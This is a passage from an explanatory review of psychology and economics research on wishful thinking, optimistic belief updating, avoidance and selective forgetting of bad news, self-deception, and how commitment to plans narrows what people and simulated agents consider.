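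The participants' bias cost them money. With £8 at stake, they identified 60.3 per cent of dangerous patterns, compared with 71.2 per cent of patterns when no loss was possible. The difference of 10.9 percentage points was worth about £0.87, or roughly ten minutes' pay on the website where they had signed up.

The dots in Experiment 4 stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Just over half said they never did. They took about three seconds per answer and were right 73 per cent of the time. The 9 per cent who always counted took about 14 seconds, were right 88 per cent of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. Among the 38 per cent who sometimes counted, a higher reward reduced the bias. This comparison is weaker than the main result, because people decided for themselves whether to count and only 36 always did, but it suggests that money helps when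 it leads people to collect better evidence. That would fit a study by Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which rewards of up to $50 did not correct football fans' excessive hopes for their team, since fans cannot check the result of a match before it is played.

The size of the threatened loss also had little effect on wishful thinking. Raising it from £0.10 to £5 increased people's anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but the 2.7-point increase in wishful thinking was not statistically significant.

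#### Losses and gains

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains among 600 people. Half started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time a particular pattern appeared. The others started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time one appeared. With 32 patterns to judge, both groups could expect to finish with £8.

People facing losses showed about 14 points of wishful thinking. Those hoping for gains showed about 5 points of the opposite, as they were better at spotting patterns that brought them nothing than patterns that brought a gain. Some may have been insuring themselves against missing out, since a participant who correctly reports that she saw no gain still gets the reward for accuracy. Consistent with this, the reversal was small and not significant among people who said they liked taking risks. Insurance cannot explain the wishful thinking about losses, because a person who wanted it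 would report the dangerous pattern.

The experiments show that a threatened loss can bias judgement when an equivalent gain does not. Engelmann and colleagues think anxiety explains the difference, but the evidence leaves some doubt. People facing losses reported only modestly more anxiety than those hoping for gains (3.32 against 2.88). In earlier experiments, more anxious people showed somewhat more wishful thinking, though the evidence for this link was weaker than for the main effect. Fear of losing may also have contributed in the factory game, where a round in the undesirable factory brought a penalty.

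### News about one's own future

In 2011, Tali Sharot and colleagues introduced a task for studying how people respond to good and bad news about their lives. A participant estimates her chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as a burglary or a car accident. After each estimate she learns how often the event happens to people like her, and later she estimates her own chances again. If the average is 30 per cent, the experimenters count it as good news if she said 40 per cent and bad news if she said 20. Sharot and colleagues found that people moved further towards the average after good news than after bad news.

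*How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) found the same pattern in a version with 32 people. Participants remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting did not explain the difference.

One weakness of the task is that an average doesn't measure anyone's own risk. Suppose a woman thinks that 40 per cent of people like her will be burgled, but puts her own risk at 20 per cent because she has good locks. She then learns that the average is 30 per cent. The task counts this as bad news because 30 is higher than 20. But burglary is rarer than she thought, so she should lower her estimate of her own risk.

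Her own odds were 1 to 4 and her odds for the average person were 2 to 3, so by Bayes' rule her locks multiplied the odds by 0.25 / 0.667 = 0.375. The corrected odds for the average person are 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 0.375 gives odds of about 0.16, or a probability of 14 per cent. A perfect reasoner would therefore go from 20 to 14 per cent, and the task would record her as moving the wrong way after bad news. In Garrett and Sharot's experiment, 84 per cent of participants thought they were at less risk than average, so scoring mistakes like this would mostly make people seem to resist bad news.

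To check for this, Garrett and Sharot also classified each item by whether the published average was above or below the participant's guess at that average. People still changed their estimates of their own risk more after good news. There was also an apparent bias when they re-estimated the average, but it disappeared once the researchers allowed for other differences between the good and bad items, especially the number of each.

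#### The statistical objections

In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016), Shah, Harris and colleagues used simulations to show how hard it is to test for optimistic updating, and concluded that no fully robust test existed. When they applied several imperfect methods to five experiments of their own, they found no evidence of the bias.

Another objection is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a person believes, on reflection, that she has a 30 per cent chance of some illness, but on a given day she might say anything from 15 to 45. If she says 45, she will probably give a lower figure next time, whatever she learns in between. In the life-events task, good news tends to follow high estimates and bad news low ones. If most estimates are fairly low, the high ones will tend to fall further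 than the low ones rise, and people will seem to respond more to good news.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, tested this by giving participants no news. Fifteen students estimated their risk of each event. They were told that the average was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. Half an hour later they estimated again. The computer had assigned an average to each event, so the researchers could sort the events into "good news" and "bad news" as usual. The students changed their estimates more for the "good news" events, although they had seen no averages. The difference disappeared when Yu and Chen compared only events with similar first estimates.

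The demonstration is clever, but the result is weak. The difference had a *p* value of 0.061, just above the usual threshold for significance, and Yu and Chen acknowledge that it does not show the original effect to be entirely an artefact. Regression also may not explain all of Garrett and Sharot's result. Their participants' first estimates averaged 44 per cent before good news and 19 per cent before bad news, with an overall average of about 31 per cent. Both sets of estimates were almost equally far from the overall average, so simple regression should have moved them by similar amounts.

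Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, ran three preregistered studies with 300 people in total, using events that people had no reason to want or fear. They still found what looked like optimistic updating, and the results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

#### The replies

Sharot and her colleague Neil Garrett have defended the effect several times. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017), they report that it appears for pleasant events as well as misfortunes. This is one of their better replies because it helps rule out an artefact that makes people readier to lower their estimates of how likely an event is. Such an artefact would look like optimism about a burglary, where a lower estimate is good news, but like pessimism about a promotion, where it is bad news.

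Garrett and Sharot also dispute the findings on neutral events. In *Failure to Replicate Burton, Harris, Shah & Hahn (2021)*, they argue that the effect did not appear in three of Burton's four experiments or in the pooled data from all 500 people. They then asked 100 people about everyday events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and analysed only those that each participant had rated as neutral. They report in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) that people responded equally to higher and lower averages. They attribute Burton's result partly to changes to the original task, including a different response scale. They did not preregister their own study, so they had more freedom in choosing an analysis than Burton's team did.

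Comparing groups offers some independent support. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (2022) replicated an earlier finding that healthy people respond more to good news than to bad news about misfortunes, while people with depression respond about equally to both. If the method alone produced the bias, we would expect it in both groups, unless they differed in some other way that affected it, such as how high their first estimates were.

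The effect is therefore probably not just a statistical mistake, but the task is a poor way to measure its size. Experimenters do not know how much a national average should change any one person's estimate, so they cannot say exactly how biased that person is.

### Tests with known odds

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by giving people news whose strength they know exactly. Many of them describe the results with a model from Markus Möbius and colleagues, who had studied how people learn about their own ability. It is Bayes' rule with three adjustable multipliers:

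after good news: new log odds = *d* × old log odds + *g* × *w*

after bad news: new log odds = *d* × old log odds − *b* × *w*

The odds are those of the welcome possibility, and *w*, the weight the news deserves, is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. For a perfect Bayesian, *d*, *g* and *b* all equal 1. If *g* is larger than *b*, the person responds more to good news than to bad. Rex, who gave unfavourable reports on his article half their proper weight, had a *g* of 1 and a *b* of 0.5. The multiplier *d* distinguishes this bias towards good news from confirmation bias, which would raise *d* above 1.

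#### Drawing balls for money

Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, tested whether money was enough to produce the bias. His 222 participants in London and Berlin knew that a computer had chosen one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, and the other with three blue and five red. They were told the probability that it had chosen the mostly blue urn, then saw five balls drawn from the chosen urn and reported after each draw their beliefs about which urn it was. The mostly blue urn paid some participants £10 and the other urn paid them £0.10, while the remaining participants got £0.10 for either urn.

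The right answers are easy to work out. If the mostly blue urn had a one-in-six chance at the start, the odds were 1 to 5. That urn is 5/3 times as likely as the other to produce a blue ball, so drawing one raises the odds to 1 to 3, a 25 per cent chance. A participant who stands to win £10 should give the same figure as one who does not.

On average, people's answers were close to Bayesian, and they responded about equally to good and bad news. Barron also compared beliefs directly, without using the model, among people who had the same information but different amounts to win, and found no statistically significant difference in any of 45 comparisons. Most individuals responded similarly to both kinds of news, so he did not find that optimists and pessimists were cancelling each other out in the average.

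Some people understated their chance of winning so that they would earn something for accuracy if they lost. Barron measured this tendency separately, using events with known probabilities, and corrected for it. The correction did not change the result.

#### News about ability and looks

Results are much less consistent when the news is about the participants themselves. Möbius and colleagues found that people responded more to good news about their ability. David Eil and Justin Rao found the same for news about physical attractiveness, but Barron notes that they did not find it for news about intelligence. Seda Ertac found that people responded more to bad news about their performance. Barron counted three economics papers that found stronger responses to good news, three that found stronger responses to bad news, and five, including his own, that found no difference.

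Coutts's experiment shows that, without a neutral comparison, researchers could easily mistake another bias for the effect of a wish. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, Coutts compared how people responded to news about themselves, news about money and news they had no reason to care about. People updated their beliefs unevenly, but to the same extent in all three cases. Coutts attributes the unevenness partly to the order in which people received their information. He also found that people changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, a bias called conservatism, which *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports is widespread.

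Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, compared how people interpreted the same news about themselves when they received it and when they only considered it. Participants took an IQ test and estimated their chances of being in each tenth of the results, from rank 1 at the top to rank 10 at the bottom. Kozakiewicz then described two boxes. The first contained ten balls numbered 1 to 10, while every ball in the second carried the participant's true rank. The computer picked a box at random and showed one ball from it to the participant, who then estimated how likely it was that the ball came from the second box.

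Suppose a participant thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of being in rank 2. If she draws a 2, the chance of that draw was 20 per cent with the second box and 10 per cent with the first. The ball is therefore twice as likely to have come from the second box, a probability of two in three. If she also thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of being in rank 7, she should give the same answer after drawing a 7.

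People gave probabilities about 10 points higher after drawing a 1, 2 or 3 than after drawing a worse number. Other participants, who imagined drawing each number in turn and answered the same question, showed no such difference. They had taken the same test and had just as much reason to want a high rank, so Kozakiewicz concluded that the feeling of actually receiving good news caused the bias.

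This is some of the best evidence for asymmetric updating. Participants would not see their results for a week, so they had little reason to prepare themselves for disappointment by being pessimistic. Kozakiewicz also suggests that a coarser message, such as "you are in the top half", might produce too little feeling for an experiment to detect, which could explain some earlier null results. But an imagined ball may differ from a real one in other ways, such as how carefully people think about it. She reduced this risk by having people who received a real ball consider every possible number as well.

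### When people want one result and expect another

Researchers could use the 2016 US presidential election to separate the effect of a wish from that of an existing belief, because many people who wanted Donald Trump to win thought Hillary Clinton would.

Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, recruited 900 people before the election and analysed the answers of 811. About half expected their preferred candidate to win, and the rest expected the other to win. Each read a short, randomly assigned passage about national polls that suggested either a Clinton or a Trump victory. Before and after reading it, they reported how likely they thought each candidate was to win.

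People changed their beliefs more when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. They also appeared to respond more to polls that contradicted their expectations, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. This was at least partly because many were already nearly certain who would win, so polls that agreed with them could barely raise their confidence. Among the 370 people who were less confident at the start, the typical shift towards the polls was 3.08 points after welcome news and 0.71 points after unwelcome news. The size of the shift hardly depended on whether the news matched their expectations.

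Trump and Clinton supporters showed the bias to a similar degree when Tappin and colleagues left out people with extreme confidence. The effect had first looked stronger among Trump supporters, again largely because some Clinton supporters had no room to become more confident.

The study randomly assigned polls to people who already had political preferences. Trump supporters may have thought that pollsters favoured Clinton, which would have given them reason to discount a poll that put her ahead and to be impressed by one that put Trump ahead. For this to explain Clinton supporters' answers too, they would have needed the opposite suspicion. The study is good evidence that confirmation bias does not explain everything, but it is weaker evidence that the wish itself was the cause than an experiment that assigns wishes at random.

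### When the effect appears and when it fails

One possibility is that people lean towards any belief that makes them happier. Thaler (2024), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this with news about other people. He asked participants, for example, what percentage of children with a certain type of leukaemia survive for at least five years. They gave the figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their figure, and judged whether the message was more likely to have come from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong.

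The message should have given participants no information about whether the source was reliable. Someone who estimates that 60 per cent of children survive, and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower, should find the messages "higher" and "lower" equally believable. If she trusts "higher" more, it may be because she wants more children to survive.

More than 1,500 people made about 5,700 such judgements. They trusted good news 0.2 percentage points less than bad news, a difference not distinguishable from zero. The same method detected bias on other subjects. Trust was 8.5 points higher for news that people had performed better than they thought, and it was also clearly higher for news that suited their political party. In one follow-up survey, 69 per cent of respondents expected good news about the world to make people happier. In another, with different respondents,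 36 per cent expected people to lean towards believing good news and 30 per cent towards believing bad news, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Pleasant news is therefore not enough to produce the bias. The news may also have to concern the person herself or a group she identifies with. This would explain why Thaler found a bias about performance and politics but not about leukaemia, though it does not explain why Barron found none when people could win £10 for themselves.

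Fear of loss explains that result better, since Barron offered only gains, and the people in Engelmann's fifth experiment were biased about losses but not about gains. But the bias doesn't always require fear. Kozakiewicz found that people gave too much credence to flattering numbers, while they responded to the other numbers much like people who were only imagining them. A high IQ score may matter to people in a way that a small prize does not.

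Clear evidence seems to limit the bias. A ball from Barron's urn was plainly red or blue, and everyone knew what was in the urns, whereas a striped patch shown for 150 milliseconds left more room for wishful thinking. But ambiguity does not always produce a bias. Barron looked at studies in which people had to form their own initial estimates, which should also make wishful thinking easy, and found that their results were as mixed as the rest.

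People also differ in how prone they are to wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues compared each participant's wishful thinking across the two halves of an experiment and found correlations of around 0.5, only slightly lower than those for skill at the task. Most people showed some wishful thinking, but some consistently saw danger more often than it was present. Those who said they often expect the worst, even when they will probably do fine, tended to show less wishful thinking, although this link was clear only after the researchers excluded people who had found the instructions difficult.

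## How do people avoid, forget or fail to use unwelcome facts?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave people evidence and measured how they interpreted it. Outside the laboratory, people can also avoid unwelcome evidence, forget it, or fail to use it. A man who expects a bad bank statement may leave the envelope unopened, or open it and decide that the bank has made a mistake. He may also accept the figure but later remember it as better than it was, or remember it correctly but book an expensive holiday without considering it.

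All four are forms of denial, but not all of them involve a false belief. If the man thinks he is probably overdrawn and leaves the envelope shut, his belief may be accurate, and he has only avoided becoming certain.

### Not finding out

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the mutation that causes it, and everyone who carries the mutation eventually falls ill. Since 1993, people at risk have been able to find out whether they carry it through a blood test with laboratory costs of $200 to $300. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they joined. Over ten years, only about 7 per cent took it.

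A person may have good reason to refuse the test, since the disease has no cure, but the result would affect decisions about work, money and children. Oster and colleagues think people forgo this information because a bad result would leave them unable to hope. People were more likely to take the test once they had clear signs of the disease, which fits the idea that they avoid it mainly while they can still hope easily.

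People also avoid facts about how their choices affect others. *Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) cites a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang in which participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1 and taking $5 would give the stranger $5, about three-quarters took the $5. In another version, the two options were equally likely to be the better one for the stranger, and participants could find out which was better for free by clicking a button. 44 per cent did not click. Among all participants in this version for whom taking $6 was in fact worse for the stranger, only 38 per cent took the $5.

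The experiment was small, but a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined similar studies with 6,531 participants in total. When participants had to ask how their choice would affect someone else, about 40 per cent did not, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was told from the start. Some of those who did not ask were probably just selfish or in a hurry. Selfishness cannot explain the drop in generosity, though, because selfish people would take the larger sum even if they knew the consequences. At least some participants would have been generous if told, and preferred not to know.

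### Choosing a source that brings good news

People who want information can still choose who provides it. In *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, Jiwa, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave 158 people a series of lotteries, each with a 50 per cent chance of winning 20 cents. Before each lottery, participants watched two cartoon "psychics" predict five example lotteries and saw how often each was right. They then picked one psychic to predict their own lottery, but never learned its result.

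Participants cared most about accuracy. When one psychic had been more accurate, they overwhelmingly chose that one, and a model in which only accuracy mattered best predicted the choices of 46 per cent of them. But when the two were equally accurate, people tended to choose the one who predicted more wins. In a second experiment, participants did not rate optimistic psychics as more credible, so people probably chose them because their predictions were pleasant to hear.

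After every 16 lotteries, participants estimated how many they had won. Those whose psychics had predicted more wins gave higher estimates and were more confident in them. The psychics' accuracy in the example lotteries did not significantly affect confidence.

It is reasonable to give some weight to a fairly accurate prediction, but one should allow for the predictor's bias. Suppose a psychic predicts a win for 80 per cent of winning lotteries and 60 per cent of losing ones. She will predict about 11 wins in 16 lotteries. A predicted win should raise the estimated chance of having won only from 50 to 57 per cent, while a predicted loss should lower it to 33 per cent. Someone who made this correction would still estimate eight wins on average. The participants' higher estimates do not prove that they failed to correct for bias, because even someone who did so would raise her estimate after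 unusually many predicted wins. Their extra confidence is harder to justify, since a predicted win from an optimist is weaker evidence than a predicted loss.

### Hearing bad news, then forgetting it

Some people reject bad news as soon as they hear it. Ditto and Lopez's participants doubted a saliva test that indicated they were ill, although a cautious person might have done the same. Kozakiewicz's experiment with numbered balls is better evidence of rejection, because the participants knew the odds and still trusted unflattering numbers less.

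Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found that people can also accept bad news and forget it later. Participants in Bonn, mostly students, took a short IQ test, were ranked in groups of ten, and estimated their chances of being in the top half. Each participant was then told whether she had done better or worse than each of three randomly chosen members of her group, so two people with the same rank could get different news by chance. Zimmermann counted the news as good if the participant had beaten at least two of the three.

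Some participants estimated their rank again the same day, and others a month later. One group that returned after a month knew from the first session that they would have to estimate their rank again and that accuracy would affect their pay. The table shows the average change in participants' estimates, in percentage points.

| News | Same day | A month later, no warning | A month later, with warning |
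|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +11 | +11 | +13 |
| Bad | −14 | −4 | −16 |

Participants took bad news at least as seriously as good news on the day they received it. A month later, the bad news had lost most of its effect, except among participants who had expected to need the information.

To find out whether people had forgotten bad news about their IQ test, Zimmermann offered another group €2 for recalling their results after a month. About 20 minutes after hearing the results, all but one had remembered them correctly. A month later, 91 per cent of those with good news were right, compared with 50 per cent of those with bad news. Those with bad news also remembered less about the parts of the session that involved the IQ test, but no less about the other parts.

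Optimistic guessing could produce this pattern without any wish to forget, but it doesn't explain all the results. If everyone forgot equally and then guessed in line with a high opinion of themselves, people with good news would be right more often. But participants who started with a low opinion of their performance also remembered good news better, and people with bad news remembered less about the test itself.

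#### Replications and related studies

Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, repeated the experiment in Lyon and found a smaller effect. In the group most like the original, 89 per cent correctly recalled good news and 75 per cent bad news, a gap of 14 points compared with 41 in the original. In their ten-day online version with 753 Americans, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent.

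Prati and Saucet mainly wanted to test whether mood explained why people remembered good news better than bad. People in a good mood recall pleasant things more easily, and most people are in a fairly good mood most of the time. If mood were the whole explanation, people in a bad mood should remember bad news better. Prati and Saucet showed some participants distressing film clips just before they recalled their results. These participants still remembered good news better (88 against 77 per cent), though the difference was not statistically significant. Americans who reported below-average moods showed a similar gap, which was significant.

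Other experiments suggest that people remember their own conduct selectively. Amelio and Zimmermann describe five experiments by Ryan Carlson and colleagues in which participants divided money with a stranger. Only those who gave less than they considered fair later remembered giving more than they had. The error largely disappeared when a computer had chosen the division, which suggests that people misremember to excuse themselves. Gödker, Jiao and Paul Smeets found that investors remembered too many gains and too few losses from assets they had chosen, and then reinvested too much.

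Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar, however, concluded that motivated reasoning did not explain their results well. In *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, they gave people feedback on their verbal and mathematical skills and measured their beliefs again a week later. Selective forgetting still seems to be real, but the first estimate of its size was probably too high.

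### Can forgetting fool someone who knows she forgets?

A person whose memory favours good news can correct for this bias if she knows about it.

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) models memory as a message from a person's present self to her later self. When the present self receives news, she can make the later self more or less likely to remember it. She may want the later self to be confident, for instance so that she keeps working at something difficult. But the later self knows this, so she does not assume that having no bad memories means there was no bad news.

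Suppose that the chance of good news is *q*, and that she remembers bad news with probability *r*. In a simple version, good news leaves no particular memory. She can then have no bad memory for two reasons. Either the news was good, which has probability *q*, or it was bad and she forgot it, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). By Bayes' rule:

probability that the news was good, given no memory of bad news = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*))

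If 50 of 100 people receive good news and 50 receive bad news, and only one in five of those who receive bad news remembers it, then 10 people remember bad news and 90 do not. Of those 90, 50 received good news, so each should think the chance that her news was good is 50/90, or about 56 per cent. A naive person among them, who assumes that she would remember any bad news, is certain that her news was good.

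Forgetting still changes the beliefs of the 40 forgetful people, who would otherwise know that their news was bad. But it also makes the 50 people with good news less sure of it. The average belief across all 100 remains 50 per cent, because 90 people are at 56 per cent and 10 are at zero. Selective memory can make people overconfident on average only if they underestimate how selective their memories are. If these people believed that they remembered 80 per cent of bad news, the 90 would put their chances at 83 per cent, and the average would rise to 75.

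This correction can even remove the reason for forgetting. Someone who normally remembers everything, including good news, would take a gap in her memory as a sign that she had hidden something bad, so she would gain nothing by hiding it. If she sometimes forgets things by accident, the gap could have an innocent explanation. This fits the results of *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2022), which shows that, for many kinds of preference, a person can settle into remembering everything, but that memory is always selective once the person forgets some facts by accident.

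It is unclear how much real people correct for selective memory. In *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack cite several studies in which people were partly or wholly unaware that their memories were selective. Zimmermann notes that his design is poorly suited to measuring such awareness. His participants could answer "I don't recall", and 25 per cent did so after bad news, compared with about 4 per cent after good news. If both kinds of news were equally common, someone who gave that answer should have been about 87 per cent sure that her news had been bad.

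### Knowing a fact and not using it

It is hardest to show that someone has a belief but fails to use it, because the experimenter has to establish that the person still holds the belief at the time. The Huntington's study comes close to showing this. Participants estimated their own chance of carrying the mutation, and doctors examined them for signs of the disease without telling them the results. As the signs increased, the real chance rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 100, but participants' average estimate rose only from about 40 per cent to 52. Among those with unmistakable signs, 11 per cent said there was no chance they carried the mutation.

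Some of these people may have been unable to notice their symptoms. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages parts of the brain that people need to recognise their own disabilities. Patients overrate their own abilities but can judge other people's accurately. In one study of people who knew they carried the mutation, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. This could explain why the people with the clearest signs were the most likely to say they had no chance of having the disease, but not why people without the mutation avoided the test.

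The study also compared what people believed with what they did. Participants who were certain they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as those who were certain they did not. Untested people behaved in most respects like those who were certain they did not carry it, even though on average they put their own risk near a half.

Perhaps the participants knew about the risk and ignored it when making plans, or they may have been acting sensibly. Retirement is usually an all-or-nothing choice, and someone with an even chance of staying healthy may do best to keep working until she knows more. Oster and colleagues prefer a third explanation, in which people adopt an optimistic belief and act on it consistently. But in their model, anyone who acts as if she is healthy believes she has no risk, which does not match what most participants said.

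Zimmermann found more direct evidence that people can know a fact without using it. When he offered another group €50 instead of €2 for recalling their test results, correct recall of bad news rose from 50 to 77 per cent. Many people therefore still had the information but did not retrieve it for a small reward. Some of the rise may have come from people guessing instead of answering "I don't recall". But if all 25 per cent who gave that answer had guessed, and half had guessed correctly, recall would have risen by only about 12 points. Zimmermann tested the €50 group more than a year after the other, which weakens the comparison.

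### Does self-deception require two opposed beliefs?

To hide a fact from herself, it seems that a person must first know it. *Motivated Irrationality* (Bordes, 2001) explains that the philosopher Donald Davidson and others therefore modelled self-deception on deceiving someone else. A liar knows the truth and intends his victim to believe the opposite. On this model, a person who deceives herself must believe that something is false and also, because she intends to, believe that it is true. Davidson tried to show how this is possible by dividing the mind into parts, so that the two beliefs can be held separately.

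Bordes shows why this view is appealing with the example of a woman who avoids all evidence that her husband is unfaithful, while telling her friends that she could never bear such a betrayal. She avoids the evidence so reliably that it is natural to think she must know what it would show.

Mele thinks that comparing self-deception with lying creates needless puzzles about how a person can believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, and how she can carry out a plan to deceive herself when she knows what the plan is. He points out that people can deceive others without knowing the truth or intending to deceive. He once caused his son to believe something false by telling him that the boy's keys were on a desk, where Mele mistakenly thought they were. In the same way, Mele argues, a person can deceive herself simply by handling evidence in a biased way until she believes something false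 that the evidence counts against.

Davidson's view doesn't easily explain what keeps the two beliefs apart. If some part of the mind separates them deliberately, it must know about both, and the original puzzle returns. Most of the evidence can also be explained without assuming that people hold two conflicting beliefs. For example, the women who doubted Kunda's article on caffeine could have doubted it without first believing it.

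Mele has more difficulty explaining why people avoid exactly the evidence that might be unwelcome, but he need not say they know what it would show. A wife who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her husband is having an affair has good reason to dread looking through his messages, even though she believes on balance that he is faithful. Likewise, the people who refused the Huntington's test could not have known its result. Bordes also rejects the idea of a divided mind, but she thinks self-deception requires more than biased handling of evidence. In her view, the person must also be unaware that her desire is causing the belief and that the evidence is against it.

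The IQ experiments are harder for Mele to accommodate, because the participants knew the bad news at first. He could say that they believed it on the day but had stopped believing it a month later, so they never had two opposed beliefs at once. But some of them could apparently still recall the news when offered €50. If such a person also thought that she had probably done well, she would be close to what Davidson described. Zimmermann measured recall and confidence in different groups, so his results do not show whether anyone was in this state. Even if someone was, philosophers could disagree about whether she believes a fact that she can recall but does not think about.

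## How does a strong commitment narrow what an agent considers?

People can also fail to use what they know even when they have no wish to avoid it, like the walker who is too busy planning her route to think about rain. Sticking to a plan usually helps, though, because someone who reconsidered every decision whenever she learned something new would get little done.

### Why it helps to stop deliberating

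In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) built this idea into a design for an artificial agent. They started from the fact that thinking takes time. Unlike an ideal agent, a real person or robot cannot work out at every moment which action has the best expected result. The longer they deliberate, the more likely it is that the world will change and make their reasoning out of date.

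A plan can limit further thinking. Once a woman has decided to attend a meeting, she has to work out how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss it and plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there.

In their design, a filter checks whether each new option is compatible with the agent's plans. The agent weighs the compatible options and ignores the others unless one triggers an override that makes her reconsider. For example, she might ignore an invitation to lunch on her way to the meeting but stop to help an injured cyclist.

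If the override is too sensitive, the agent will keep stopping to reconsider plans that she then decides to keep. If it is not sensitive enough, she will develop a form of tunnel vision, ignoring options that she would have chosen if she had thought about them. But one missed opportunity does not show that she should have been more open to changing her mind, because any filter that saves time will sometimes screen out a good option.

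Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this trade-off with simulated agents that scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid. "Bold" agents finished each plan before making another, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time checking plans that were still good. When the grid changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they gave up sooner on holes that had disappeared.

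Whether an agent does better by rechecking its goal can depend on how often goals disappear and how long checking takes. Suppose each target is ten steps away, and checking whether it is still there takes a fifth as long as a step. A bold agent never checks, while a cautious one checks after every step and switches to a new target if the old one has disappeared. If a target has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing during the time a step takes, then in the time needed for 1,000 steps the bold agent will reach about 90 targets and the cautious one about 78. If the chance is 20 per cent, the bold agent will reach about 11 and the cautious one about 14. If each check took as long as a step, the bold agent would do better in both cases.

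This defence of commitment applies more easily to plans than to opinions. A woman who decides to attend a meeting can reasonably assume that she will be there, because her decision makes it likely. But when a detective decides that a man is guilty, his guilt becomes no more likely. The detective may have good reason to stop looking for other suspects, since searching takes time, but this doesn't justify misreading the evidence she already has.

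### Experiments on commitment

Peter Gollwitzer and Heinz Heckhausen proposed that people think differently before and after they make a decision. Gollwitzer (2018) calls this the mindset theory of action phases in *The Goal Concept*. In a 1990 experiment, some participants weighed a personal decision they had not yet made, while others planned how to carry out a decision they had already made. Both groups then finished some incomplete fairy tales. Participants who had been weighing a decision more often had the characters deliberate, while those who had been planning more often had them act.

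Making a plan can also affect what people believe. In a 1989 experiment, Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney asked participants to judge how much control they had over a light by pressing or not pressing a button. When the light came on often regardless of what they did, participants who had just been planning how to carry out a decision overestimated their control. Those who had been weighing a decision were more accurate. People generally like to feel in control, so commitment may have made wishful thinking easier here. Gollwitzer and his collaborators did much of this research, and a large independent retest would give a better estimate of the size of the effect.

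Commitment to one goal can also make other goals harder to bring to mind. James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski called this goal shielding and reported six studies of it in *Forgetting all else* (2002). Typically, a brief reminder of one goal made people slower to recognise words related to others. The effect was stronger when people were more committed to the first goal, and weaker when the other goals would help them achieve it. Goal shielding helped people make progress, as Bratman's argument would suggest. But recognising a word slightly more slowly is very different from overlooking an important alternative. Other researchers have also had trouble replicating many experiments that use subtle reminders to activate goals, so these results need more caution than the others in this section.

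J. Edward Russo and his colleagues found that even a slight early preference can bias how people read evidence. In experiments from the 1990s, participants read about two options, such as two restaurants, one feature at a time, and then chose between them. After each feature, they said which option it favoured and which was ahead overall. Other people rated the same features without making a choice. The choosers tended to think that a neutral feature favoured whichever option was already ahead.

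In a later study, Russo, Kurt Carlson and Margaret Meloy used this tendency to lead people to choose an option that was worse by their own standards. They found out which option each participant preferred, then later presented the same information again, starting with a feature that favoured the other option. A majority chose the option they had previously considered worse. The basic effect has held up well. Michael DeKay and his colleagues found it in choices between gambles, and Carlson and Russo found it in mock jurors.

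The participants in these experiments usually had no initial reason to prefer either option. They may have come to want the leading option to win, or they may have wanted their judgements to be consistent. Russo and his colleagues later found evidence for the second explanation. A wish to be consistent is a motive, but it supports whichever conclusion comes first.

In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division would receive the first $10 million, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then learned whether that division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money on average. The other three groups gave the previously funded division between about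 $8 million and $9.5 million on average.

Someone who chose a division probably had more faith in it than someone who did not, so prior belief could explain some of the difference. If so, people should also have given much more to a division that did well when they had chosen it, but they did not. This suggests that they were trying to justify their earlier decision. Later results have been mixed. In 1993, Scott Armstrong and colleagues found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons with 365 people. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that, on average, people put more into a failing project when they are responsible for starting it.

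### The Mayfield fingerprint

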